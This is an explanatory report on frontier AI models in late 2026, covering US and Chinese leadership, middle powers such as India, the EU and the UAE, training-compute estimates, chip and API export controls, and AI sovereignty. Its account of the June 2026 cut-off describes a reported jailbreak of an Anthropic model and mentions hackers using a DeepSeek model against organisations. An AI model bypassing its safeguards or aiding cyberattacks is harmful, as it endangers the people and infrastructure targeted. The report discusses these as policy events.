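# National frontier AI models: the US-China contest, the middle powers, and the consequences for governance

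## What a frontier model is, who builds them, and what one takes to train

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring, but by early 2026 several models that were free to download scored far above it. Almost all frontier models are large language models, systems that take in text (and usually images) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software.

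Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a report on 30 November 2026 that counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from all of Europe, including the United Kingdom (Adevărul, *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*, 2026). Which models count as notable is debatable, but no plausible recount would raise the European figure much. India, the UK, the European Union and several other governments are now paying to change this balance. Whether they can depends on technical facts about what a model is and what it costs.

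### Weights, training and access

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Training is the search for good values for the weights. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model.

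The search has two stages. In pre-training the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have been a little more probable. The quantity that falls as this goes on is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

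where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that text seldom surprises has a low loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own series of such figures. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, read the values off the chart as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. Each company measures loss on its own text, so the number cannot rank companies against each other, and it misses whatever a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers.

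Those gains come largely from post-training. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts (for code, the grader can run the program), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in all of this training.

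A developer with a finished model has two main ways to let others use it. The first is API access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, block requests, raise prices, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It can also sell different versions to different customers. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, is the same underlying model as Anthropic's public flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic limits Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers.

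Developers can instead publish the weights. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machines and sends no data back to the developer, who cannot later change it or switch it off. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and published copies cannot be recalled. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private, and some licences restrict use or forbid commercial use.

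### Who stands at the frontier in late 2026

Three US companies hold the lead, and all three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Parekh found that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has an index that separates the models more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon to lead that index with a score of 65.

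These models are all closed, and customers can use them only through an API. Qwen4-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in the same fortnight, is also closed. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but they decide case by case whether to release a model's weights.

The strongest model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

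Europe's contender is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* covered its weights and Kimi's in the same week's news. The headline overstates both models' standing, since the article's evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one financial research benchmark. There is no published figure for how many months Mistral Large 4 trails the frontier.

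Sarvam 105B, the largest home-grown model from the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The company claims the model's performance is comparable to that of recent open models from abroad, Financial Express reported. Even if that is true, India's best model is about as far behind the closed frontier as those open models are.

### Measuring the lag

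Published estimates of that distance disagree. Epoch AI published the most carefully specified one on 29 May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted the best model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits.

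The average lag was four months under the 5 per cent rule, which is lenient. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher. The gap averaged 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests, and the leading closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks, found much the same trend in both, and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor carried over, Epoch's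 four months would be nearer eight. The analysis also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may run the models badly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives a more recent estimate, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days at its release, and it grew over the following month only because time passed without a new open release. A single lag figure therefore depends a good deal on the day it is measured, and Epoch's practice of averaging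 over months is sounder.

When Kimi K3 appeared in July, analysts told Shen that it could cut the Chinese lag to weeks. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind at release. Tom's Hardware reported current estimates that the lag could instead grow to nine months, because the US government has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies and US developers have made distillation harder. These projections rest partly on hearsay about delayed releases.

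Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index this autumn so that developers cannot train on most of the test, and Chinese models slipped slightly on the new parts. This fits Epoch's suspicion about tuning. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so one fixed set cannot fairly compare models across years. This objection weakens claims about the long trend more than it weakens any single score.

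Cybersecurity should be measured separately because it is where a short lag matters soonest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models on hacking tasks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) examined two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each attempted five times, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack unaided. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps over roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that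 a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

AISI's headline range is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests through most of 2025. AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models. The result does not carry over to other skills. AISI also warned that the figure does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

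Later evidence suggests that they had not done so by the autumn. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding dated 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the change from "four to seven" to "six to seven" does not show a trend.

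### Middle powers

A middle power in AI is a state or bloc with real economic and technical weight that does not lead in frontier AI. China counts as a leader, even though its best published model is three months behind, because it has several companies (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba) within months of the best and produces dozens of notable models a year. By that standard, the United States and China lead, and everyone else with enough weight is a middle power.

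Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch lists its models under the United States because an American company owns it. British researchers help to build frontier models that Britain does not control. The government's own technical expertise is in AISI, which few other states can match.

The EU fits only as a bloc. Its 27 members have different budgets and companies, and Mistral is primarily a French firm. Collectively, they have a large market, common rules and the ability to pool money, for instance for the AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) the EU wants to co-finance. The EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Snabe report, which proposes raising that share to 15 per cent by 2030.

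India has a large economy and a very large pool of engineers, but little hardware. Sarvam says its planned cluster of 10,000 chips would be the biggest in the country. South Korea has a smaller economy and fewer engineers, but Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside every advanced AI chip. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* treats memory and advanced chips together as the binding constraint on China. Because other countries depend on South Korea for this memory, it has technical influence regardless of how well its own models perform.

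The United Arab Emirates is hard to classify. Its population is around a hundredth of India's, and its claim to belong in the group rests on capital and cheap energy. It was early to build a model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B with open weights in May 2023, though Epoch estimates that training it took about one ninetieth of the compute used for GPT-4. Money counts as weight in this field because it can buy chips and researchers, so the UAE belongs in the group for as long as the sellers are willing to sell.

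### How much compute a national model would use

Sarvam's plan makes a useful worked example. The company says that it will train a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch on 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips within six months. It has published no figure for training compute, but anyone can make an estimate:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

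Four assumptions go in.

- All 10,000 chips work on the one run throughout.
- Each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the peak for the top parts of the Blackwell family. Lesser Blackwell parts are slower.
- Utilisation is 40 per cent. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and large runs stop and restart when hardware fails. Anything from 30 to 50 per cent would be unsurprising.
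- The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

Ten thousand chips at that speed have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation they would sustain 10¹⁹, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. The total would be 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 30 per cent utilisation and 9.7 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is harder to keep stable, could roughly double the total. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would halve it.

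As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest training compute estimate for any model was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. That is a little over six times the compute of Sarvam's hypothetical run. To match it, Sarvam would have to run the same cluster for about 19 months, or use about 64,000 chips for the same 90 days. The table compares the hypothetical run with other models for which Epoch AI gives both a compute estimate and an index score.

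| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Falcon-40B | UAE | May 2023 | 2.4 × 10²³ | Confident | 104 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | France | April 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Speculative | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
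| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |
| Sarvam's planned run | India | not yet released | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | assumptions above | none |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Half a year later, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but an error large enough to erase a factor of ninety is hard to imagine. The compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly because methods improve and spread. Distillation and tuning for public benchmarks may also account for part of Kimi's score, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

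On paper, Sarvam's cluster offers more than ten times the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, so a shortage of chips alone would not stop it from training a model at the open-weight level of early 2026. How its run would compare with the current frontier is unknown, because Epoch has published no compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for the flagships that followed them.

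### The rest of the bill

A run like the one above, with ten thousand chips for 90 days, uses 21.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 to $5 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $65 million to $108 million.

Governments have larger budgets than that. India's cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, for its national AI mission in March 2024, to cover computing, data, skills and start-ups over five years. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories in February 2025. The US companies' commitments are far larger still. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing capacity at about $750 billion and Anthropic's at about $895 billion. India's whole mission comes to less than a five-hundredth of either, and the EU fund to around 3 per cent of OpenAI's figure. The comparison is loose, since the companies' commitments run over many years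 and depend on revenue that may not arrive. But there is a similar gap in physical capacity. The Snabe report estimates that by the end of 2026 two data-centre sites in the United States, with a combined 2.4 gigawatts, will have more AI capacity than all of Europe.

If one run costs about $100 million, the rest of the money goes partly to work other than pre-training, the stage most people mean by training a model. Pre-training has become a small item. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, post-training rises from about 5 per cent to a projected 55, which leaves more than a third for everything else in late 2026. A newcomer with few users would divide its compute differently, so these percentages do not apply to Sarvam, though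 it would face the same kinds of expense.

Before a developer commits a whole cluster to a three-month training run, its researchers train many smaller models to learn which design and which mixture of data will work. Most of those models never reach a customer. A team that has only enough compute for the final run has to copy other people's choices or guess. Qian says a lack of compute for trying new ideas is one reason Chinese companies struggle to recruit researchers now working in the United States.

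Pay is also lower at Chinese labs, where Qian puts salaries at about an eighth of US levels. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, which shows that a small staff can get close to the frontier, but also that losing even a few people could seriously harm such a company.

Data used to be the cheap part of training a model. Chinese text makes up about 1.1 per cent of the web, so Chinese and American developers largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet. Post-training needs expert-written solutions and simulated workplaces in which a model can practise a task and receive a score, which the internet does not supply. Companies pay specialists to produce these, and Qian notes that Chinese labs still buy them from outside suppliers. A national programme to build a model that is good at the country's own languages or law will have to commission much of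 this material itself.

Serving a model to users also takes chips, and a model with reasoning switched on may generate thousands of tokens before the user sees the first word. Anthropic and OpenAI charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their top models, and Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in November 2026. That income helps pay for the next model. A national model with a small user base has the same fixed costs but no comparable income. Those costs recur with each new model, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and its successor ten weeks later.

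## How the United States and China control other countries' access to AI

Countries that do not build their own models get AI from abroad through chips to run models on, API access to closed models, and open weights. The US government has the most power over chips and APIs because American companies design the leading chips and run the leading closed models. The Chinese government's power comes mainly from open weights because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

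### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It rates each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so they have a TPP of 40,000. Its older H100 has about 16,000.

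Before November 2026, the United States required a licence to export chips above a set rating to any of about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same rules apply to anyone who later resells the chips, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

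US policy towards China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and set up licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April it had tightened the rules for China itself by telling Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to stay under the limits, now needed a licence. By August it had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that it would judge applications for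 such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and train their models there. To restrict this, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence since 19 November 2026 for anyone, anywhere in the world, who supplies advanced chips to a data centre knowing that it will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

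At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, as assumed above for Sarvam's cluster, chips totalling 12 million TPP would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B took the same amount and Kimi K2.5 two and a half times as much. If a Chinese lab were a data centre's only Chinese customer, it could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model without triggering the rule, but a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take more than seven months.

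The limit treats linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading customers across connected sites. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS presumes the chip supplier knows a licence is needed. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence when someone else uses the rented chips to train models for a Chinese company. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says earlier rules already restricted some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable.

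The rule also affects countries it does not target. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that Commerce may add more countries. A middle power can therefore lose easy access to chips, even without a dispute with the United States, if US officials judge that it polices its data centres badly.

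The United States pairs these restrictions with offers to other countries. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and government agencies help finance them. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supply chains from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and the UK were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026.

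The United Arab Emirates has the most specific terms. Since BIS changed its country groups in July 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. Buyers on an approved list need no licence. These terms are generous, but BIS can change them, and data centres in the UAE must also respect the November limit on Chinese customers.

### The June 2026 cut-off

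On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for the use of a model through an API for the first time. The requirement followed a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon raised the matter with the government, and the administration holds that Anthropic then failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

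At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick made no exception for allies. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

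The order depended on users' nationality, which an AI company does not normally know. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether someone in Chicago is Canadian or American. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process with clear rules. Anthropic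 had an obvious interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was.

On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to question the use of export controls on a model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

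Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed offline. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and partly restoring it did little for them.

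On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had already shown officials what the model could do, and it told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the government picking customers, according to The Indian Express (2026). OpenAI had received no public order like the one Anthropic received, so Washington can evidently delay foreign access just by asking.

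Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on the release of these and future models. The commitment on future releases matters most to foreign users because it gives officials a say before a model reaches anyone. This influence is less visible than a cut-off and harder to challenge in court.

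No second order of this kind appears to have followed by early December 2026. The latest Commerce measure is the November chip rule.

### What was legally new

Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a BIS regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

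Lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote in an analysis published by Mondaq (2026) that Commerce had taken several unprecedented steps. It treated a model as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code. It treated remote use of the model as an export. It also used a provision about particular countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

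The claim that remote use is an export is the most disputed, and it matters far beyond Anthropic because every foreign customer of an American cloud service uses it remotely. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

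Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely argument that access to a model gives away some of its technology if a foreign lab can ask it enough questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. With great effort, an engineer can sometimes recover human-readable source code from the machine code a customer receives, yet BIS does not count giving machine code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may require far fewer resources than reverse engineering. It also does not cover weights. Someone who holds the weights has the working model, so a licence requirement for foreign employees who handle them is easier to justify.

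The US government had other ways to restrict access, but each had problems. Commerce could have argued that an individual answer is controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter was about the models and named no such items. Commerce could also have added the models to its general list of controlled goods, but it had already abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have created a category for model weights. Treasury sanctions reach some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

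Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit, which left a court little to decide. Commerce has not renounced its theory and could use it again. The November rule does not rely on that theory, because its licence requirement applies to the physical chips in the data centre. The rule also deleted the export category for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025, which covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. The United States therefore has no listed export category for weights, while China is proposing one.

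### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A follower can win users by publishing its model weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue in exchange for trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Developers who build on the weights may also buy paid services, and Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud.

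A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers can keep using it without Moonshot, and neither Beijing nor Washington can turn the model off. But the company still relies on Moonshot for the next version. Models become outdated within months, so a firm that has built its products around one Chinese family of models has a good deal to lose if publication stops. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, raised this concern about Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks that ending publication could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

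### Will they stop?

Fear that China will restrict foreign access to its AI models has grown since July 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos. On the same day, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might be close because open models were rapidly catching up with the frontier.

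On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. His next point was about security and "controllability", terms often paired in Chinese law (Webster 2026). Some observers took his support for open source to mean that China would not restrict open-weight models, but Webster concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

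On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology made the government's first formal move by proposing to add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Beijing has used the catalogue as leverage before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business.

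For large models the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures.

Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), both read the tests as alternatives, meaning that a model need meet only one. The compute test may cover few models at present, if Epoch is right that Kimi K2.5 took a seventeenth of the threshold. The size and ranking tests would cover the models that foreigners most want. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. Separate entries would ban exports of any model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data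 law, and of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

The draft's practical effect depends on how the model reaches the foreign user. The table applies to a model above one of the thresholds.

| Route to the foreign user | Treatment in the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No control |
| Weights already public | Exempt |
| New open release | Automatic licence may be available |
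| Chinese company runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Foreign company runs the model on its servers under a private licence | Export, needs a licence |

Beijing would let foreigners keep sending prompts to its best models but would control transfers of the models themselves, almost the reverse of what Washington did in June. A Chinese company that serves foreign users through its API keeps its revenue and can still monitor for misuse, and Beijing can still order it to cut off the service later.

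The least certain part is how the rules treat new open releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes an exemption for technology already in the public domain and a separate "automatic authorization" for open-source technology. A new model is not public before its developer releases it, so it would probably need the automatic authorization, and the ministry that grants this can stop doing so. Colville asks whether the requirement will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control Chinese open source.

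One part of the October announcement has been in force since the 16th. Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, including by licensing model weights. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry had never before required interim registration for a draft catalogue, and it is collecting data for its final decision. The public consultation ended on 15 November. The catalogue changes were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

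Companies have kept publishing models under the registration rule. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad by 22 October, six days after the rule took effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Its predecessor was well above the parameter threshold, so this release is the best evidence that Beijing does not currently want to end publication.

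Alibaba, however, released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is weak evidence of pressure from Beijing, because Alibaba also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before the export ban was proposed. Stronger evidence from the same article is that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before release. The ministry had given misuse against critical infrastructure as a reason for the controls, and researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Foreign users may well continue to get Chinese weights, but with the most dangerous abilities weakened.

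### What still works on a country that has the weights

A country that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on its own servers could keep using it against the wishes of both the United States and China. Neither an API cut-off nor a Chinese export ban would disable that copy. The ban would withhold the next version, however, so the copy would fall further behind newer models each month.

Nobody can run a model's weights without chips. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so three servers with eight chips each can hold the model with room to spare. A government that already owns those 24 chips can run a copy for its own officials as long as the hardware lasts, even if Washington refuses it any more licences to buy chips. But serving millions of people takes many copies and thousands of chips, and training a successor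 takes thousands more, so a refusal would keep the country's AI small and increasingly out of date.

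## What makes an AI model sovereign

A government with its own copy of Kimi K3 cannot be cut off from it, but a Chinese company trained the model. People disagree about whether such a model counts as sovereign AI, largely because they use "sovereign" to mean four different things.

### Location, ownership, origin and control

Keeping a service's data and servers inside the country, which some people consider enough to make it sovereign, gives limited protection. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold, wherever the servers are. Local servers would not have helped in the June cut-off either, because the Commerce Department's order depended on the user's nationality.

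Others judge sovereignty by who owns the developer. A foreign government has less power over a domestically owned company than over the local subsidiary of a company from its own country. But ownership can change, as it did when Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014.

South Korea's science ministry cares most about a model's origin, meaning who trained it. A state whose own engineers have trained a model knows what went into it and can train another.

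In terms of control, a model is sovereign if the state can keep running it, inspect it and change it whatever a foreign government or company decides. This sense matters most if the events of June are repeated. A downloaded Kimi K3 largely meets this standard, while a Claude model in a Frankfurt data centre does not.

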